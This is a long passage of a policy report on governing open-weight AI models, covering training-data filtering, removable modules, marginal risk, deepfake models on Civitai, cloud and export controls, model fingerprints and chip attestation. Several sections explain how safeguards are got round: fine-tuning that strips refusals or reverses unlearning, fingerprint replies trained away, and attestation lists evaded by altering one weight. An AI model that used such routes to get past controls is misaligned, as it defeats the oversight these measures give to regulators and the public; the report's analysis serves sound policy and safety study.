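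The models were also too weak to be dangerous, and the questions were a harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. An extra defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, made the filtered models less able to use dangerous passages that a user pasted in. But no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage. This weakness matters less when the passage is easy to find, because the attacker could have read it without a model.

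OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of text from several biological datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as the hosted o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The most likely explanation is that a model trained on half the documents about a subject still gets many chances to learn the same facts. A regulator who asked only whether a developer had "filtered for safety" would have accepted both methods, even though OpenAI's barely worked.

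Filtering training data is better at removing knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. A model can write abuse or try to comply with a criminal request without having learned any rare facts, and O'Brien and colleagues think this is why filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models safer. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model trained without harmful material may be unable to recognise malicious requests. This weakness is tolerable in an open-weight model, because attackers can remove its refusals anyway.

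### Removable modules

Another drawback of filtering is that it removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers, who need much of the same virology as somebody making a weapon. A developer could train one model with the virology and another without, but for a leading model that would mean paying for a second enormous training run.

The modular method that Amodei mentioned in July is meant to produce both versions at once. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a study by AE Studio and Anthropic, describes models with a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. During training, general text updated the core, while text about virology always updated the virology module but updated the core only about half the time. A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the complete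 model on its own servers for approved laboratories.

To measure what a model had lost, the researchers compared it with an ordinary model of the same size:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to do as well on a subject ÷ its full training.

A ratio of 1 means the modular model predicts text on the subject as well as the finished ordinary model. A ratio of 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

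Roland and colleagues tested module deletion on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and producing five versions of a model took a fifth as much training. When half the training text had no subject labels, deletion worked better than filtering, with a ratio on removed subjects of 0.60 compared with 0.85. If a filter misses an unlabelled virology paper, the whole model learns from it, but in a modular model most of what is learned seems to end up in the virology module. This could be a considerable advantage, because nobody can perfectly label trillions of tokens.

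The results are far from showing a safeguard that a regulator could rely on. A ratio of 0.60 indicates that the model retains some knowledge of virology, although part of the ratio reflects the ordinary English that every model needs to predict a virology paper. The researchers attacked their models with only about half a million tokens, about 1/600 of the number used in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, and describe this as a limited adversary. They did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They also warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used the method in its production models, and is not sure it ever will.

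*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) proposes applying the same idea to existing models. The developer would move hazardous knowledge into added parts of the model, delete those parts before release, and then use a light round of "unlearning" to remove what remains. This would spare the developer from training a new model from scratch, but fine-tuning has often reversed unlearning.

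Testers therefore have to try to undo the safeguards before release and state how much fine-tuning they used, because "resists fine-tuning" could mean half a million tokens or 300 million.

### Marginal risk and its ratchet

A model that can provide dangerous help may still pose little marginal risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models. It found too little evidence of such risk to justify restricting the weights then available, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to restrict later models. The finding covered models much weaker than those of 2026, so it is poor evidence about Kimi K3, but the method is still in use.

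OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene afterwards. At first it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1, which was somewhat weaker in SecureBio's tests. Partway through the process, other developers released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that gpt-oss no longer stood out, so its marginal risk had fallen even though the model itself had not changed.

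This conclusion was fair for one release, but as a general rule it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Suppose a regulator blocks any model that would enable more than ten additional serious attacks a year, and five developers in turn publish models that each add eight. All five pass, and the public faces 40 more attacks a year. A limit of 25 on the total would have stopped the fourth model, which would have raised the total to 32.

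But under a limit on the total, a regulator might block a careful developer's model after a reckless developer has already published an equally capable one that enables 40 attacks. That would prevent no attacks and deprive legitimate users of the model. Marginal risk measures what a single decision will change, but it misses the risk that builds up over a series of decisions, so Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well. A regulator could consider both by comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date, instead of with last month's release, and making an exception where an equally dangerous model is already out.

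### Four to seven months

An open model that matches what a hosted model could do last winter may still add marginal risk, because attackers can use it without facing classifiers or account bans. How long they have to wait for such a model depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated this gap for cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

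The institute trusts the network result less because it comes from fewer tests, and nobody was defending the simulated networks. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not tune its setup for them. It also warned that the figure does not predict how soon open models will match the big jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At the measured pace, they would do so between August and November. The finding that Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models suggests it may take longer.

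Opponents of restrictions can argue that such a short gap makes restrictions pointless. They can say that an open model will be able to do by autumn whatever a hosted model can do this spring, so withholding a particular set of weights delays access to those capabilities by a few months at most. Both open models in the institute's comparison were Chinese, and an American law against publishing weights would not have delayed either.

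Supporters can answer that a few months is a long time in computer security. The institute calls the gap a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same help without safeguards. On this view, each remaining month becomes more valuable as the gap shrinks.

Which side is right depends on how long defenders need. Suppose an open model would match a hosted one after five months, or after seven with a restriction. The period of exposure is the time defenders need minus the time they get, or zero if they finish early.

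| Time defenders need | Exposed without the restriction | Exposed with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 0 months |
| 3 years | 31 months | 29 months |

In the first row, the restriction achieves nothing because the defenders would be ready without it, while in the second it removes the whole danger. The third row might describe a biological threat for which no vaccine exists. The restriction shortens that exposure by only a fifteenth, but two months without a pandemic weapon in circulation could be worth more than the restriction's benefit in either of the other rows.

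The institute's figure supports neither side by itself. It measures how much time defenders get under present policy, which mostly leaves developers free to publish, not how much time a restriction would add. The added time depends on how many other developers are close behind and whether the restriction also applies to them. If one company is about to publish and a foreign rival not covered by the restriction is three weeks behind, blocking the company gives defenders three more weeks.

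### Attackers and defenders with the same model

The preparation time also helps some defenders less than others. Members of Project Glasswing had early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have to wait for an open model. Even Hugging Face had to fall back on one in July. And after a defender finds a flaw, other people still have to install the repair.

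Price also matters, because cheap attempts help anyone who can fail repeatedly without being stopped. The UK institute calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their fine-tuned gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. An attacker who failed hundreds of times on a bank's live network would probably set off alarms, while the bank could test its own systems repeatedly. But an attacker who downloads a program's public code can search it for flaws in private, with no limit on failures.

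A weak open model may therefore favour defenders on monitored systems, but attackers on old, unmaintained software. This does not apply to biology, where, as Amodei pointed out, defences take years.

### What a test before release cannot cover

Even a very good test measures a model only with the tools and knowledge available at the time. OpenAI's biology result improved a good deal when the model could browse the web, and Wallace and colleagues cite research in which dividing a task among several copies of a model worked better than the simple setup they used. Someone may invent a better setup a year later and apply it to the same weights. If gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it managed its time and tools badly, software that manages them for it could make it more dangerous without further training.

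Other people may also improve the weights. METR points out that the review left out the possibility that a biology start-up retrains the model at great expense, for legitimate reasons, and then publishes the result. An attacker could start from that version without needing the start-up's budget. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a million-dollar budget, which is generous for one person but not for everyone who might work on the model over several years.

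Testing can also miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI did not try to maximise gpt-oss's ability to help with AI research, because it judged that the model was far from dangerous there. That was probably right, but a test can only examine the abilities its designers choose. Testers also missed the weakness in Claude Fable 5 that Amazon's researchers found soon after its launch, and a developer that had published the model's weights could not have patched every copy. In the formula for the value of a withdrawal power, better testing lowers p, the chance of finding a serious hazard after release, but cannot bring it to zero.

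A developer can allow for some of this by leaving a margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on a test, and that better tools and further training typically add 25 points over the two years after release. A hosted model could launch with a score of 55, since its provider can retest it and add restrictions as the tools improve. An open-weight model would need to score below 35. Both developers would meet the same safety standard, but the open-weight limit is 20 points lower because its publisher can't intervene after release.

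The 25-point figure is the weak part of this calculation, because nobody knows in advance how much outsiders will improve a model. Before publishing the weights, the developer could host the model for a few months and let outsiders build tools around it and fine-tune it under supervision. This would replace some of the guesswork with evidence while the developer could still change its plans.

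## Controls on hosting platforms, cloud providers and chips

After a developer publishes a model, other companies still control some of what people need to use it. A hosting platform can refuse to store the file, a cloud company can refuse to rent out machines, and chip makers could build processors that run only approved software. How much use each company can prevent depends on how much the user relies on it, and someone who already has a small model on a laptop may not need any of them.

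### Deepfake models on Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share image models. Many users fine-tune an open-weight image generator, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, on photographs of one person so that it can produce realistic pictures of that person doing anything. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how common these fine-tuned models had become.

The three Oxford researchers collected the records of every Civitai model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant the model was for making photorealistic images of a real person. They then took 15,349 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux variants from Civitai and Hugging Face and judged from names and descriptions which ones depicted real people. Finally, they read both platforms' rules and examined how hard such models were to make. For ethical reasons, they did not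 run any of the models.

They found 34,439 models with the tag. People downloaded them about 14.9 million times between November 2022, when Civitai launched, and the end of 2024. In the hand-labelled sample, 96% of the deepfake models depicted women. Some of the targets were not well known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Most of the tagged models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that needs little computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file. Some creators said they had needed only 20 pictures, and one online tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a good home computer.

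These figures count files and downloads, and one download might produce no images or thousands. They also leave out models shared in private groups. It is hard to tell how many of the models were meant for sexual images. Only 0.2% were tagged "nude" and 14.5% "sexy", but Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags.

That prohibition covered the pictures on the site but not the models, so an uploader could comply by advertising a model with inoffensive pictures. Civitai was stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic images of minors. This suggests that a platform can keep a class of models off its pages if it tries.

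In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. It cited new laws in the United States and Europe, but payment companies had also been pressing it to tighten its rules, and it lost its card processor the same month. Payment companies can regulate a website that sells memberships more effectively than academics can, because they collect its money. But they aren't accountable for how they do it, since they can cut off a site without proving that a model is illegal or hearing an appeal. They have little influence over a site that charges nothing.

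In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number in the Oxford study, and there appears to be no public count of where the others went.

### What a removal achieves

Hugging Face already had a stricter rule than Civitai's old one, prohibiting any content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented". In the hand-labelled sample, 197 of 5,158 variants on Hugging Face (about 4%) were deepfake models, compared with 1,884 of 10,191 on Civitai (about 18%). The rule may explain part of the difference, but the two sites attract different users, and the researchers selected the samples in slightly different ways.

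Hawkins and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face acts mainly when somebody complains. It would struggle to do much more by hand, because it had more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. At ten minutes per model, reviewing them all would take about 330,000 hours, or about 185 years of full-time work for one person.

Hugging Face removes some models. In June 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained the model and used it to post thousands of messages on the forum. People who had already downloaded the model kept their copies.

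Removing a model therefore prevents future downloads from one website but leaves existing copies in use. How much this helps depends on how the harm happens. With deepfakes, each additional user may create another victim. The tagged models on Civitai had averaged more than half a million downloads a month, and many of the people involved were probably curious or malicious but not very determined. If a ban makes most of them give up, it prevents a good deal of abuse, even though anyone with 20 photographs can make a new model in an evening. No amateur could train a replacement for a model that could help start an epidemic, but one surviving copy might be enough to help someone start one.

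The Oxford study suggests that platforms could also ban the people who upload the models. But the deepfake models on Civitai came from many different people. The most prolific of the 2,804 uploaders had posted 975 models, under 3% of the total, and nearly half had posted only one.

A platform that wanted to enforce developers' own rules would often find none in a model's documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% of the models had documentation that referred to an acceptable use policy, a list of what users must not do with the model, while 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models, which made up almost a fifth of the sample,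 but the models' pages did not mention it. Chae and colleagues doubt that courts would enforce a policy that users had no fair chance to see.

The platform must then rely on its own rules or on legal requirements, such as California's duty on hosting platforms, which starts in January 2027.

### What a cloud company can see

Large models need more hardware than most people own, so many users rent it from cloud companies. What a cloud company can see depends on what it rents out.

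| What the customer buys | What the company normally sees | What it would need to do to see more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers from a model that the company runs | The account, the prompts and the answers | Keep the records for longer |
| A machine on which the customer runs a model | The account, the number of processors, the hours and the amount of network traffic | Search the machine's disks or memory |
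| A machine with encrypted memory | The same | Require the customer to install reporting software |

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a Truth on the Market commentary that opposes most restrictions on open weights, argues that firms providing access to models, like the company in the first row, are often best placed to act against misuse.

Renting out a bare machine is more like renting out a warehouse. The landlord knows who the tenant is and how much electricity they use, but has to open the door to learn what is inside. Someone who takes a thousand processors for two months is probably training a large model. Removing a model's refusals leaves much less of a trace. In the European example of a model with 400 billion weights, it took 2.4 × 10^18 operations. If eight processors each managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would finish in

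2.4 × 10^18 ÷ (8 × 4 × 10^14) = 750 seconds,

or less than 13 minutes. From the outside, a hospital adapting the same model to its own records would look similar, and would probably take longer.

The law could require cloud companies to inspect what customers run on rented machines. The companies would then be reading radiology reports and lawyers' letters, which many customers rent their own machines to keep away from AI companies. Even if software did the reading, someone would have to check the suspicious cases, and the records would attract thieves. Customers with the most sensitive data might respond by buying their own hardware, as could customers planning a crime, and nobody else could then see even the size of their computing jobs.

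Requiring cloud providers to verify customers' identities and cut off those caught misusing a model would intrude much less on privacy. It would detect few crimes by itself, but it would help investigators who had already traced an attack to a rented machine.

American regulators have moved towards requiring companies to identify their customers, but not to inspect those customers' models. A proposal under President Biden would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained certain powerful models, but it never took effect. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access", the renting of advanced chips in someone else's data centre. The rule requires suppliers to know who their customers' customers are. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule imposes duties on companies that supply the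 chips and on those that operate them, including companies outside the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the practice the rule aims to stop: Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but apparently could rent them in countries such as Malaysia.

ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's computing power for AI, so the rule could slow the training of new Chinese models, including open-weight ones. The rule does little about published models, because whether a customer can rent chips doesn't depend on how dangerous the model they want to run is. ChinaTalk also points out that a rule focused on foreign data centres might move the rented computing to data centres in the suburbs of Washington.

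The department may not have the authority to do all of this. WilmerHale notes that the department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The department had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought the bill was necessary. The rule had not yet come into force when WilmerHale described it on 18 November.

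### Where export controls can reach

Export controls are attractive to a government that wants to act quickly because they already exist, as Anthropic found in June. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, September 2026), Khawam argues that they can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". According to the summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, those chokepoints are the supply of computing power and the services that help people customise models. Government attempts to control the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles.

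Restricting access to computing power is a good way to control large models. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial hardware and expertise, so the risk from those models lies mainly with well-resourced groups. But these groups are also the best at getting around restrictions, which weakens the control. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination.

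A narrower control would apply to customisation services. If a company offers to adapt a model for a foreign military, the government can forbid the service even though the weights are public. A ban would matter most where the customer lacked the skill to adapt the model itself. It would not stop people from removing a model's refusals, since free tools do that in minutes.

The weights are harder to control because American export rules have generally not covered published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted qualifying open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

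A government that wrote a new rule for open weights would have to decide how developers could comply. An export licence depends on who receives the item and where they are. Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check every recipient's identity, which would destroy open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. This is the exclusion argument applied to customer checks instead of monitoring. A developer could require people to apply before downloading the model and reject some of them, but it could not stop an approved applicant from sharing the file.

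American developers might also argue that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends designing any licensing system as though weights were protected. One view is that a file of numbers is more like a machine part than a pamphlet, and another is that people learn from, study and discuss weights, much as they do computer code. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, Vagle worries that if the government lost a court case on this question, it might be unable to regulate the release of weights at all for some time, and that if it won, it could restrict models with few checks on its power.

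American controls would also not cover models published in other countries. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that these include the leading Chinese models. The US government could punish American companies for using a Chinese model, but when a German company downloads one from China, there is no American export to license.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that China's draft controls of October 2026 would add 40 technologies to the country's export list and ban the export of 14 of them outright. While officials consider the draft, exporters must register before they transfer any of these technologies abroad, for example by selling or licensing them. It is not clear what counts as exporting a model. An open licence offers the technology to everybody, arguably including foreigners, but a registration system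 designed for named buyers does not fit a public download well. If China required a licence before publication, it could prevent a release.

### Fingerprints for files and models

A platform that has removed a model needs a way to recognise it if someone uploads it again. The easiest method is to calculate a hash, a short code derived from the whole file. Identical files always have the same hash, so the platform can automatically check every upload against a list of forbidden hashes. But changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so this method only catches unmodified copies.

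A model fingerprint is meant to survive small changes. One version works like this:

1. Before publication, the developer trains the model to give strange replies to a few secret prompts.
2. It keeps the prompts and replies to itself, or shares them with trusted platforms.
3. When it finds a suspicious model, it sends the prompts and looks for the replies.
4. If enough of them match, the suspicious model is probably a descendant of the original.

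If an unrelated model has a one in a thousand chance of producing each expected reply, and the replies are independent, the chance of three matches is one in a billion. Even a short test can therefore be convincing.

To test whether a suspicious model derives from its own, the developer needs access to it. The prompts that trigger the identifying replies also have to stay secret, since anyone who knows them can train the replies away. Further fine-tuning or merging with another model may remove the replies by accident, so their absence is only weak evidence that the model came from somewhere else. LoRA add-ons are harder to test on sites such as Civitai, because the uploader shares only the small add-on file and users get the original model elsewhere. The platform would have to combine the two before testing them.

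A successful fingerprint test shows which model a copy was derived from, but it does not show who altered the copy or stop it from running. A private copy on an offline machine will never receive the test prompts. Fingerprints are useful mainly for enforcing a platform's ban, and perhaps for showing which developer's model was used in a criminal's service.

### Chips that prove what they are running

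Since every copy of a model has to run on a processor, some researchers want to put the safeguards there. The basic technique is hardware attestation, in which a chip produces evidence of the software it is running. In outline:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching key that can check the chip's signatures but cannot forge them.
2. When a program starts, the chip calculates a hash of the program and, if the rules require it, of the model's weights.
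3. The chip signs the result with its secret key and sends it to whoever is checking, such as a regulator.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with a list.
5. It records the result, or sends back permission to continue.

Some processors can already run a program in a protected area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. Gomes cites an experiment that ran a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in one, but most such systems work on ordinary processors, and the graphics processors normally used for AI were about 12 times faster on average. A more ambitious proposal, FlexHEG, would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules. For instance, it could confirm that a training run had stayed below a set number of operations, without revealing anything else about the run.

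Attestation proves which file a chip is running, but this has limited use. If the checker blocks the models on a list, an attacker can change one weight to produce a file that is not on it. If the checker allows only the models on a list, the altered copy will not run, but neither will a hospital's harmless adaptation until someone approves it. With two million public models and more every day, that would mean licensing a large part of the world's experiments with AI. Checking what a model does would require testing each model or reading its output, which brings back the privacy problem.

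A remote off-switch adds an expiring licence, which the chip checks locally and renews from time to time. If the authority refuses to renew it, the chip slows down or stops when the licence expires. Gomes points out that this can work without a permanent internet connection, since someone can deliver the renewal by hand to a military base or a factory.

Shorter licences stop abuse sooner but make outages at the licensing authority more disruptive. If a licence lasts 90 days and the authority discovers abuse at a random moment, the chip will keep working for another 45 days on average. A one-day licence would stop the chip within a day, but a breakdown at the authority could cut off thousands of innocent users just as quickly. Revocation also disables the chip but not the model, so an attacker who has kept the weights can move them to another machine, while anyone else sharing the chip loses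 their work.

### Old chips

Almost no existing chips support either technique. Data centres will keep using their current processors for years, and people can run smaller models on laptops and gaming computers. Gomes accepts this but argues that governments can require the safeguards in new chips and wait for the old ones to wear out. He compares this to phasing out leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals, where the world accepted a long transition.

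The comparison fits training models better than running them. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of the chemicals, so halving their use does a lot of good even if some factories cheat. Training a leading model is somewhat similar, since it takes thousands of recent processors at once, and assembling that many old ones would get steadily harder. But running a finished model may take only one machine. If 95% of the world's computing power had the safeguards, an attacker could use the other 5%. The approach is therefore more promising for detecting the training of new models than for controlling the use of published ones.

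Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the proposed Chip Security Act, which would make American companies verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. This might help to catch smugglers, but knowing where a chip is does not reveal which model is running on it.

### The case for governing hardware

Gomes makes the fullest case for putting safeguards in chips. He uses the term "open-weight paradox" for the idea that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. In his April 2026 paper, he argues that files are too easy to copy for any government to contain, as the United States discovered when it tried to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s. Chips, however, are physical, expensive and made by very few companies. If the safeguards were in the chips, he thinks, developers could publish weights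 widely and poorer countries could use them, while somebody could still check how the models were run.

He proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs. The most capable models could run only as individually registered copies, to prevent unauthorised duplication. Chips would also have to report regularly that they were following the rules, or lose some of their functions. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the system and respond to violations in stages.

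The second rule would lock a model to certified chips, so its release would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Yet Gomes writes that his rules restrict neither what people can build nor how they deploy it. The rule is also far from practical. One system he cites for moving protected programs safely between machines worked with up to 16 kilobytes of data. A model with 120 billion weights, at half a byte per weight, takes up 60 gigabytes, nearly four million times as much.

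The larger objection, which Gomes raises himself, is that the proposal shifts control from the companies that run hosted models to whoever controls the chips. He cites warnings that governments could use such controls to watch or shut down computing they found inconvenient, and that even America's allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, so buyers would have few alternatives.

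He proposes dividing the power, so that a chip would execute an order only after several parties had signed it. The system would record every licence, check and shutdown in logs that nobody could secretly alter, and independent auditors would examine them. Civil society groups would have seats on the oversight body and could challenge its decisions. The rules would expire unless governments renewed them, and the method of checking a chip would be an open standard that no single manufacturer owned.

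These protections would help. Under them, an American commerce secretary could not have shut down a model with one letter, as happened to Claude Fable 5. But requiring several signatures makes every order harder to issue, including the justified ones. If five of nine governments had to agree, any five could block an order to stop a dangerous operation. Logs are better at exposing abuse than at preventing it. An audit might vindicate a company months after its chips were shut off, by which time it could have gone out of business. The protections also depend on the countries that make the chips accepting limits on their own power, and those countries could build the shutdown mechanism without the committee meant to approve its use.

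Disabling a chip would also cause more disruption than cutting off access to a hosted model. National Law Review reports that President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit in June that American AI would lose customers if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Businesses that shared his concern could use a downloaded model instead. A switch in the chip would stop that model too, along with every other program that depended on the same processor.

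The first of Gomes's rules, a signed record of large training runs, avoids most of this. It would not require anyone to read users' prompts or approve their models, and it would not need an off-switch. It would only have to cover data centres big enough to train a leading model. A regulator could use the record to learn that a powerful model was coming while the developer still held the only copy, and ask for tests before the weights were published.

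## Oversight by deployers, users and independent researchers

Many faults and abuses are discovered only after people start using a model. A doctor may notice that a summary gives the wrong dose, or a bank's fraud team may trace strange payments to an AI assistant. Some supporters of open weights therefore want oversight to rely mainly on the people who deploy, use and study models, with less required of the developer after release. This works reasonably well when whoever runs a copy wants it to be safe and can learn of its faults. It works badly when nobody knows who has a copy, and hardly at all when the person running it intends harm.

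### The Columbia Convening

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this approach. It reports the results of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. Mozilla and Columbia University funded and hosted the meeting. The paper's co-authors include staff of Meta, Mistral and Google DeepMind, which publish open weights, and of Hugging Face, several universities and non-profit research groups. In 2023 the organisers had gathered more than 1,800 signatures for a letter calling openness "an antidote not a poison", so the meeting was unlikely to recommend keeping weights private.

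The participants held that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model inside it. They wanted safety tools that anyone can inspect and adapt, and a say for the communities that AI affects. Their research agenda covered five areas: ways for the public to contribute to safety work, better content filters, a fuller set of open tools, safeguards for AI agents (systems that take actions such as booking travel), and a broader account of what counts as harm. The agenda informed parts of the French government's AI summit in February 2025.

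The most practical result was a map that sorted existing tools by hazard and by stage of work, from preparing data to monitoring a finished system. The participants openly acknowledged what was missing.

| Hazard | Example of a tool | Gap the participants found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child sexual abuse | Programs that match pictures against databases of known material | They miss new and AI-generated pictures |
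| Violence, hate and other harmful content | Llama Guard, a model that checks requests and answers | Few tools monitor a model in use |
| Bias | Collections of sentences that test for stereotypes | The map lists no tools for filtering or monitoring |
| Loss of privacy | Presidio, which finds and hides names and card numbers | No standard test compares how well models protect personal data |
| Jailbreaks and similar attacks | Prompt Guard, which looks for hostile instructions | Defences built in during training are mostly research prototypes |

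The report also compares 20 content filters, of which 13 work only in English and only one can handle images. Filters also make mistakes. Early versions of Google's Perspective rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay". A hospital in Lyon that wanted a filter for French-speaking patients would have had few to choose from and would have had to test them itself.

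The shortage of monitoring tools matters most here. Several of the tools listed under monitoring are watermarks, which help to identify AI-generated content but do not record how anyone uses a model. If a law had moved the monitoring duty from developers to deployers in 2025, deployers would have lacked the tools to carry it out. Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, an organisation that builds free safety tools, such as consoles in which staff can review suspicious material and report it to child-protection bodies. There appear to be no public figures on how many deployers use these tools, so it is unclear whether they have closed the gap.

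François and colleagues focused on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill. They left out determined, experienced attackers and measures taken during a model's original training, and they said little about who should pay for harm. Their proposals are therefore meant to help well-meaning deployers, and it would be unfair to criticise them for failing to stop a group such as GTG-1002.

### Can a model be safe by itself?

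Much of the theory behind this approach comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a model usually lacks the information to identify a harmful request, because the harm depends on facts outside the request.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing. A typical phishing email tells an employee that a deadline is near and asks them to open a link, as thousands of honest emails do. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model that refused to write any phishing emails would also have to refuse to write honest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these are the scanners that check incoming mail and the lists of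 dangerous web addresses. They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated images of child abuse, which are harmful however they are used.

The argument seems right for phishing, and it applies to hosted models too. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a hosted provider can also review an account's past requests, and that fear of losing the account may deter some people. They therefore suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. An open-weight developer could comply with that rule, because it would cover only the copies the developer runs itself.

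Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons, where it is weaker. They say that the information is already on the internet, that the laboratory work is the hard part, and that most questions about such work concern ordinary biology, so a model that was certain not to help a terrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Since their essay, however, gpt-oss has done well on laboratory know-how in OpenAI's worst-case tests, so models may be starting to help with the laboratory work, whose difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor thought would protect the public.

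Their argument shows that a model is bad at judging intentions, but a model that never learned virology does not have to judge them, so safety is partly a property of the model. Cullen (2024) replies to the essay along similar lines in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

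Deployers are better placed than developers to deal with harm that depends on who is asking and why. Developers can better deal with danger that comes from a model's rare abilities, because they can act before anyone else has the weights.

### Five tasks

Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, lists responsibilities for safety in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). An expanded version names a primary actor for each safety measure and often a secondary one. Under it, developers filter the training data and test the model before release, hosting platforms moderate what they store, and companies that adapt models or build products add safeguards for their own use. According to the guidance, developers will find it difficult to make others follow their advice.

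Oversight after release involves five tasks, and open weights make some of them easier and others harder.

| Task | Deployer | User | Independent researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observing use | Can record requests and answers in its own product | Sees only their own conversations | Sees nothing unless a deployer shares its records |
| Finding faults | Can test the model on cases from its own work | Can notice answers that look wrong | Can examine, attack and retrain the model |
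| Reporting incidents | Can report what its records show | Can complain to the deployer | Can warn the developer or publish |
| Correcting the system | Can add a filter, retrain the model or switch it off | Can stop relying on it | Can publish a repair that others may ignore |
| Sanctioning misuse | Can warn or suspend its users | Can complain, sue or call the police | Can do little except expose it |

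Someone who runs a model at home is both user and deployer and can do everything in the first two columns, which is useful for oversight if they are honest.

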